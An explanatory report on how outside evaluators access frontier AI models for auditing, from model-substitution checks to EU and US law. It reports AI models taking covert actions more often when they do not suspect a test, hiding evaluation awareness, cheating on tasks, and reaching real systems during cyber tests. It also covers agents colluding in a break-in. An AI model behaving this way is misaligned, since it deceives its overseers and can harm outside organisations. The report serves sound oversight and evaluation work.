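Lu and colleagues have the provider declare every configuration it may use. The auditor collects evidence from each one and rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the results. With the same evidence, this cut the false accusation rate for one model from 68.6% to 1.4%. Across the experiments, the method ranked a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service over 99% of the time on average, while no earlier method reached 77%.

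| Method | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About ten answers per prompt from each source | A provider can mix in genuine answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | A copy of the weights, and one answer per prompt from the service | Unavailable for most closed models |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Log-probabilities for one token | Shows that something changed, but not what |
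| Lu and colleagues | A list of permitted configurations, and samples from each | The provider must declare them all |

An audit interface could make this check easier for an evaluator than it is for an ordinary customer. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests like Gao's and Zhu's with checks that use a shared random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. If a developer let an evaluator set the seed on both the audit connection and the public service, the two should give the same answers, apart from small rounding differences, if they run the same model. Remote attestation would give stronger evidence of which model a server had loaded, and Cai and colleagues measured that it reduced total output by less than 3% on a busy server running a small model.

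Evaluators should also get access directly from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of model access that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The researchers had no way to verify which model they were using.

### When the model stays the same but the system changes

A deployed model can behave differently from the audited one even if their weights are identical. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests during an audit, but the developer later loosens it because it annoys customers, and it then blocks only 80%. Four times as many dangerous requests now reach the model. A new system prompt can have a similar effect, and a tool such as web search can give the model information it lacked during the audit.

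Evaluators need to know which model a name refers to. The model identifier in an API request may be an alias or a snapshot. An alias is a general name that the developer points to newer models over time. A snapshot is a name, often including a date, for one version that is meant to stay fixed. An audit of an alias can become outdated as soon as the developer points the alias to a newer model, so evaluators should test a snapshot.

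Even a snapshot, or fixed version of a model, comes with limited guarantees. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reviewed the documents of six companies and found that only Anthropic promised without restrictions that a fixed version would stay the same. That promise did not cover the filters, default settings or infrastructure. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights but a new safety filter. In October, Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in a changelog, but the responses did not show it.

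Facchini also tested whether an audit stays accurate for a year. The models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. One OpenAI snapshot received the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. The overall pattern changed by more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the strictest statistical test. A repeat five weeks later gave similar results to the second round.

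This is moderate evidence that a model snapshot's behavior can change over time. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or only how it ran the model, and the 2025 records do not include the model name the server returned.

Developers do not reliably warn people about model changes. Facchini found notice periods ranging from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed any notice. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice before retiring a model, but gave three in the cases Facchini could check.

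Facchini proposes that every response identify the version that produced it. For an audit, the response would also have to identify the system prompt, filters, tools and sampling settings. A developer could publish a hash of each instead of the contents, so an evaluator could see that the system prompt had changed without reading it. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to report the right hashes, but a false hash would be a specific claim that an investigator could later disprove.

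Evaluators should save the developer's description of the system on the day they test it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a model whose maximum input grew from 1,048,576 tokens in the preview to 1,310,720 in the final product. Anyone who compared the preview with the later specifications could have wrongly concluded that the preview was a different model.

### When the model recognises the test

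Matching the weights, filters and settings is not enough if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Its chain of thought sometimes includes signs that it suspects a test, such as a remark that the scenario looks artificial, but these don't show whether the suspicion affected what the model did next.

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, an evaluator has to change that suspicion and keep the rest of the test the same. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, reports such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. The researchers measured how often the model took covert actions, such as hiding something from its users. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The starting rates differ,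 so the second result is not simply the first in reverse. But both suggest that o3 behaved better when it suspected a test, and a test it recognised could have missed nearly half of its covert actions.

An ordinary API does not let an evaluator stop the model partway through its reasoning, delete or rewrite a sentence, and have the model continue from the edited text. To allow this experiment, the interface must return the raw chain of thought and accept an edited version of it. Evaluators should also make similar edits to unrelated sentences to check whether editing itself changes the model's behaviour.

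Editing the text cannot remove a model's unwritten suspicion that it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, the chain of thought showed evaluation awareness 0.8% of the time, while tools that read activations found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. At those rates, an evaluator who only read transcripts would miss most cases. Apollo Research also cites a later Anthropic analysis, which used a tool that translates activations into words and found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

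These figures are less certain than the ones for o3. A tool that reads activations may react to test-like wording in the prompt, whether or not the model has concluded that it is being tested. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in several such tools. The 6.5% and 16% are therefore better read as signs of a problem than as measurements of its size.

Adjusting the activations gives better evidence, because it shows whether the model's behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies a common method to six open models. The researchers record activations while a model handles test questions and while it handles real users' conversations. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, c, which they add to the activations a at one layer:

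a′ = a + α × c

A positive α should make the model treat the prompt more like a test, and a negative α more like a normal conversation. Anthropic similarly suppressed activations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Testing can make a model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which models hid unsafe behaviour during tests, and other work in which they were more deceptive on benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversations. Evaluators therefore cannot correct their results by assuming that every model is a little worse than its test results suggest.

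More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, just as varied driving conditions help the EPA catch cars that detect emissions tests. Evaluators could base their prompts on real conversations and keep the prompts secret. But they still have to stage the most serious situations, such as a chance to disable a company's security, and a capable model may notice that they are staged.

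### Whether outside evaluators should get the same access as insiders

Anthropic could run these experiments on Mythos Preview because its own staff could adjust the model's activations. Apollo Research and AVERI propose that outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what a developer's internal evaluators relied on. A developer could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked equally well. The argument may still be sound even though both organisations have an interest in the proposal, since testing models is Apollo Research's business.

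Developers would probably object that employees are easier to vet and supervise than outsiders, and that every extra function creates another way to leak secrets. Offering "functionally equivalent" access partly addresses this. An evaluator can test for evaluation awareness without seeing the activations or the direction c, so the developer could keep both on its servers and let the evaluator choose only the prompts and the value of α. The evaluator would then have to trust that c represented evaluation awareness, though it could check this by trying the method on prompts whose effect it already knew.

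Developers could also object that internal research tools are often unfinished, and that making them reliable enough for outsiders takes engineers away from other work. This is a fair reason to delay access briefly or to have the developer's staff help outsiders use the tool. It is a weak reason to refuse access if the company has already used the tool to support a release.

The adjusted model also differs from the one users get. Changing its activations may damage its abilities or cause odd behaviour unrelated to tests. Evaluators should therefore report results for both versions and check whether adjusting the activations in a random direction has the same effect.

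A more serious problem is that parity rewards developers who study their own models less. A company that never studied its model's activations would owe outsiders no access to them. Apollo Research and AVERI partly avoid this by also proposing minimum access that every developer would provide: the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. Parity would then add to this minimum.

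The case for parity is strongest when a developer publicly cites an internal test as evidence that its model is safe. If the company says the model behaved well even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, an outsider should be able to repeat that test. The case is weaker for exploratory research that supports no public claim. Evaluators are in a poor position to negotiate for parity themselves. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

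## How evaluators get access today

As of late 2026, evaluators usually test unreleased models by agreement with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this testing. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work under contracts or less formal agreements, and some specialise, such as the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Academics mostly have access only to the public product, sometimes with subsidised queries.

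The terms of American government testing are especially hard to find out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a secret federal framework for evaluating which advanced models companies can release. The group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records about it, but they revealed very little.

### The usual terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside evaluators in unusual detail. By default, evaluators get models and information that OpenAI intends to make public. OpenAI provides further access, such as to a helpful-only model, when it thinks a test requires it. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check the facts. OpenAI offers all evaluators payment or free use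 of its models, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

The contract excerpts are stricter than this summary suggests. They treat a model's outputs, and any findings based on them, as confidential if the model is still unreleased when the evaluator wants to publish. An evaluator therefore needs written permission to report a fault in a model that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

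METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under similar terms in June 2026. It used an API and signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR still reported catching the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The approval process therefore did not block every unfavorable finding, but readers cannot tell whether it changed anything else.

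Evaluators also work under technical limits. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company said evaluators had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still faced caps. Asked about record-keeping, one company said it would check with evaluators before keeping records of their prompts. Another offered to keep no records on request, but said this was not always possible with new models, which are the ones evaluators most want to test in private.

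Some evaluations in 2025 lasted only about a week, and testers were still complaining of short visits in July 2026. Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that visits are short, access is limited and tests are expensive because companies grant access voluntarily. This is convincing for the short visits and limited access, but less so for the expense. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder hacking test that would require unpublished software flaws. These can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and a right to test the model would not lower that price.

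### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

A developer can also refuse access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

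The refusal was a sharp change from September 2025, when Anthropic said that government researchers received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations, and data on its safety filters.

Ticong leaves the reason open. Only selected American organisations can use Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it in the same way. The institute had reported unauthorised behaviour by Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier. That report may have influenced the decision, but Ticong gives no evidence that it did.

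UK AISI could still study Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model. But Fable blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows, so UK AISI would learn less about what the model can do by testing Fable. UK AISI could find the same faults in a later test of Mythos 5.1, but not in time for Anthropic to fix its safeguards before launch.

### What METR learned from withheld evidence

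METR has also examined the evidence behind developers' safety claims in more depth than an ordinary model test allows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR investigated OpenAI's agents and found that hundreds of them had taken part in it together, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other.

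In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger. Three METR reviews of these reports give the best evidence of the difference withheld material can make.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic said none of them believed it could. But five had at first given a more worrying answer, and METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly retracted it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim.

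The survey questions, which Anthropic also shared privately, had a bigger problem. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50% within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

Some of the private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped Anthropic's case. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports of such automation. An evaluator reviewing an unreleased model would have no record of public use.

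In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that readers of the public version could not see led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

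METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. By then, Anthropic had shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

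The terms improved over the year. In April and October, Anthropic could veto the whole review, but it did not do so or redact anything. METR said in April that it wanted to limit such rights to redaction. The November terms look closer to this, since Anthropic could redact non-public information and METR could say whether its findings depended on what was missing. However, Anthropic heavily redacted the wider assessment.

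### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations that will take part: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models.

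Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

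Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week visit to OpenAI starting in early December. Transluce staff will see raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, and Transluce will publish what they asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. But Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public cannot test. Those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's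 board.

Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

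The table compares these arrangements with METR's earlier work.

| Evaluator and date | Subject | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March to April 2026 | Anthropic's claims about automated research | Non-public documents and answers to questions | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | API access to two versions, with raw chain of thought | OpenAI had to approve the post |
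| METR, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Remote access for ten business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's claims about misalignment | Internal version of the risk report | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic's claims about automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose |
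| Apollo Research, announced November 2026 | OpenAI's training, tests and internal use of models | Six staff inside the company for four months | Redaction, and limits on reporting what employees say |
| Transluce, from December 2026 | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | On-site work for six weeks, with raw chain of thought | Redaction, and no results on internal-only models |

The evaluators with the deepest access in the table study the company as well as the model. None of these arrangements is a standing interface that another evaluator could later use on the same terms.

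### Security rules after the testing incidents

Outside testing can cause harm. In summer 2026, several models acted on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to stay within simulated networks. According to OpenAI (2026), UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to make its tests more realistic, while Irregular had left a connection open by mistake. In both cases, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that the evaluators could measure their full abilities.

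UK AISI started the tests on 25 July and noticed the problem on 28 July, then contained it within about an hour. It has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that they resumed under new rules, which apply to every organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards. These evaluators should:

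- run the test in a sealed environment, normally without internet access, and check the seal before every evaluation;
- have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision;
- confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a solution outside the test;
- tell the model what it may and may not do, as instructions and not as claims about its surroundings;
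- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

The rule about instructions exists because Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real. An instruction not to use the internet, by contrast, stays valid even if someone leaves a connection open.

These rules look reasonable, and Anthropic says it follows them too. They also require the developer to do more, because an evaluator cannot monitor a model's reasoning through a connection that returns only its answers. Small groups may struggle with the extra work, which will use up part of an already short visit.

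Anthropic was also at fault. It admits that it relied largely on the set-up of the test environment, without enough other defences, and that its models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also missed one of the incidents at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The company found a fourth only after assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, which turned up a set that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

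### How much discretion developers should keep

Developers have sound reasons to control some of the terms of access. OpenAI's reasons are confidentiality, security and factual accuracy, and the summer's incidents give developers another, the safety of the tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their methods are inconsistent because technical standards are lacking. The Forum represents the companies that would have to give access, but both points are plausible. They support setting requirements for evaluators much more strongly than they support letting each company choose its own evaluators.

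That choice is the main threat to independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators they select. "Entirely" slightly overstates this, because companies don't select the staff or methods of government institutes. But the Mythos 5.1 decision shows that a company can still exclude such an institute. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

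Even generous access may not produce strong evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluations are useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. In METR's April review, for example, the employee survey was still weak evidence after METR saw its questions, though seeing them let METR explain why. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient time to be assessed.

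More than 100 researchers and evaluators signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would leave developers much less discretion. They ask for several independent evaluators at each company, with access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Developers could redact information only for a limited time, to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI's programme has several evaluators but gives them much less access than the letter proposes.

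The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after unflattering findings. But funding would not help an evaluator if no company gave it access again. Transluce, for example, hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a longer study with deeper access, but the two have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating its next visit with the company.

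## What access the law requires

The European Union can order a company to open an AI model to government testing. American state laws on advanced AI instead require published safety plans, incident reports or audits, and include little detail on how an auditor would get access to the model. None of these laws specifies a test interface the way JTAG specifies a port. Two older laws dealt with similar problems. The United States required a standard diagnostic port in every new car, and the EU's Digital Services Act gave researchers a right to data from large online platforms.

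### The European Commission's power to test a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including the ones behind chatbots. It lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, evaluate a model to check whether the company is obeying the Act, but only if the information the office has already demanded is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, without meeting that condition. In both cases it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The official text is on the Commission's *Article 92* page.

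The European Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Fines under these rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Source code is the least useful item here for a language model, because most of what the model does depends on its weights. The "further" means therefore matter more, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists them. The Commission may ask for the weights, internal access, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using it. It may also ask for every level of access that the company's employees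 have.

The regulation also deals with the usage caps that evaluators complain about. The Commission's decision may set minimum requirements for speed and volume, and the company must remove any constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. For example, an evaluator who needs 30,000 queries to look for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries would take 30 days under a cap of 1,000 a day, but only three days if the Commission required the company to allow 10,000 a day.

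In practice, the regulation doesn't require developers to build anything until they receive a request, and each request contains its own specification. The regulation doesn't define "system state", which could mean the model's activations, the text of the conversation or the memory of the software around the model. It also doesn't specify how long an evaluation should last.

Outside evaluators can't invoke Article 92 themselves, but the Commission may appoint them as independent experts, from a standing list, through a tender, or directly from the Act's scientific panel. It must take into account any contract an expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against the most experienced candidates, such as METR and Apollo Research, because most of their experience comes from agreements with developers.

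### What the industry objected to

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026. Two trade associations, CCIA Europe (2026) and BSA (2026), asked the Commission to narrow it. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft. The table compares the associations' main requests with the final text.

| Subject | What the industry asked for | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | BSA wanted them removed from the list | Kept |
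| "Modify system state" | BSA wanted "inspect" only | Kept |
| Employee-level access | BSA wanted it removed, and CCIA Europe called it a dangerous precedent | Kept |
| Limits on scope | Both wanted access tied to what the evaluation needs | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives" |
| Switching off the developer's logs | Both wanted this power removed | Kept, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require |
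| Choice of expert | CCIA Europe wanted a right to object | The developer may submit reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe wanted four weeks instead of 14 days | At least 21 days |

The industry won some procedural changes but hardly any reduction in access. Its best argument was BSA's point that regulators expect developers to guard model weights closely, and that a European demand for them could encourage governments with weaker security to demand them too. The Commission will rarely need a copy of the weights, since most white-box tests can run through a remote interface. But giving up the power to demand one would have been unwise, because a developer could then offer a poor interface and leave the Commission with no alternative.

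BSA's objection to "modify" is weaker. It feared that officials might alter a live product, but an evaluator who changes activations or fine-tunes a model can work on a separate copy. Stating this in the regulation could have met the concern.

Logs can reveal what an evaluator suspects, but they also help to trace misuse, so both sides have a point. BSA proposed a jointly agreed logging protocol, which the final text allows. A log held by a neutral party would probably satisfy both sides.

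In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for an explicit right to versions of the model without safeguards, evaluation periods long enough for the model's complexity, and published summaries of the findings. The final text contains none of these. The Commission could still ask for a version without safeguards, since the list of possible types of access is open-ended, but the public has no right to learn what the Commission finds.

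### How the Commission has used its powers

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage informally with developers until 2 August 2026. After that date it could compel them, but it had few people to do the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of recipients at more than 30, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity,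 safety and copyright.

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered outside evaluation as well as security. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

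These reports describe requests for information, and none mentions a demand for access to a model. Inadequate answers could lead to such a demand, since they would meet Article 92's condition for a compliance evaluation. An open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter urges the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models. Negotiating access may have been easier because both companies knew that the Commission could now compel them to grant it, though neither has said so.

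The extent of the Commission's power over unreleased models is also unclear. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore argue that Article 92 does not apply to an unreleased model, the kind evaluators most want to test.

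### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, full access to the developer's documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They may get this access remotely, for example through an API. They may see source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and checks based on the data and documentation have not been enough to decide this.

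Annex VII applies to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some products before sale. A notified body that isn't satisfied with the developer's tests must run its own. If every other reasonable means of checking has failed, it may also request the trained model, including its parameters, subject to the law on trade secrets.

Under these provisions, evaluators can examine the model's internals only after documents, data and ordinary tests. This protects secrets well, but an evaluator who suspects hidden behaviour might have to spend months on documents that are unlikely to reveal it. The annex matters mainly for some biometric systems and for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, because developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems certify themselves.

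Nobody has yet tested any of this on a large scale. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### "Adequate" access in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice does more than Article 92 for private evaluators. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits them to having independent external evaluators test their most advanced models before release, with "adequate" access, information, time and resources. Appendix 3.4 only partly explains what "adequate" means.

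| Resource | What the Code names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought "as appropriate", and the versions with the fewest safeguards | Which of these a given risk requires |
| Information | The system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results | How much, and in what detail |
| Time | At least 20 business days, as an example that suits most cases | Whether a shorter visit breaks the Code |
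| Computing and support | Enough for long, parallel and repeated runs, with help from engineers | Any figure for queries or computing power |

The words "as appropriate" would let a developer defend almost any level of access from AL1 to AL3 on Charnock and colleagues' scale. For example, an evaluator could argue that adequate access must include fine-tuning, because Appendix 3.2 names it as a way to bring out a model's abilities, but the developer could reply that Appendix 3.4 doesn't list it. The Code also doesn't specify the data format or the software for requesting data, so an evaluator who moves from one developer to another may have to rewrite every test.

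The 20-day guideline is equally hard to enforce. Anthropic has signed the Code, but METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. This is not necessarily a breach, because the 20-day figure is only an example and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators to meet its commitment.

Under one of the two exemptions in Appendix 3.5, a developer needs no external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one that has already passed the full risk assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This exemption is sensible for small updates and should exclude most major releases.

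The other exemption is easier to abuse. It applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it may still release the model. The appendix does not set the terms the developer has to offer during the search. If a company demanded a veto over publication and every good evaluator declined, it could claim that its search had found nobody.

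The security terms apply to both evaluators and developers. Evaluators must have their own security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. Developers must not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without express permission, a stricter rule than some companies have offered voluntarily. People who might be able to read or alter unreleased weights also need background checks.

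Appendix 4.3 of the Code suggests limiting the rate of output from any interface that can reach the weights, to slow theft of the weights. A strict limit would also slow down an audit, and the Code gives no guidance on how to balance security against audit access. A cap on the total amount of data output would hinder most tests less than a cap on queries.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. The state has to verify those claims using reports, incident notices and whistleblowers, because the law does not let it query a model. New York's RAISE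 Act takes a similar approach.

In 2026, three states passed measures on outside audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) summarises the measures. It comes from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to some of the bills.

| Measure | Main requirement | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | None |
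| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year, as well as a framework | The summary mentions none |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups to write standards for auditors, and a compulsory register | Depends on the standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | None |

Illinois goes furthest, but the access rules the Transparency Coalition mentions concern the audit's results. An auditor could meet an annual requirement mainly by reading documents and interviewing staff. A yearly audit is also poorly suited to an industry in which one company may release several models in a few months.

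California's two laws may matter more for an audit interface, because the working groups could include technical access in their standards. But AB 1405 bans anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit. If the state interprets "audit" broadly, university researchers might have to register before publishing a test.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes three proposals pending in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, giving the regulator strong leverage to ask for access. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to providing access directly,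 because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Legislators have some excuse for leaving out the details. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A law that named today's best tests would soon be out of date. But this is a better reason to leave specific tests out of the law than to leave out specific kinds of access, since reading an activation is the same operation whichever test uses it.

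### The diagnostic port in every car

American car law specifies the diagnostic access that manufacturers must provide. In 1990, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to require diagnostic systems that detect faults in a car's emissions controls. The connectors had to be "standard and uniform", access could not require a code or device available only from the manufacturer, and the output had to be readable without special decoding equipment. New cars and light trucks have had the resulting system, called OBD-II, since the 1996 model year.

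Engineers at SAE, a professional body, wrote the technical standards, and regulators made them compulsory. These define a 16-pin connector, a set of requests and a list of fault codes. The code P0301, for example, means a misfire in cylinder 1 in any make of car. The standards also fix the arithmetic. A tool that asks for the engine speed gets back two numbers between 0 and 255, A and B, and calculates

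speed = (256 × A + B) / 4 revolutions per minute.

If the car returns 26 and 248, the engine is turning at 1,726 revolutions per minute. A cheap reader can therefore work on cars from every manufacturer.

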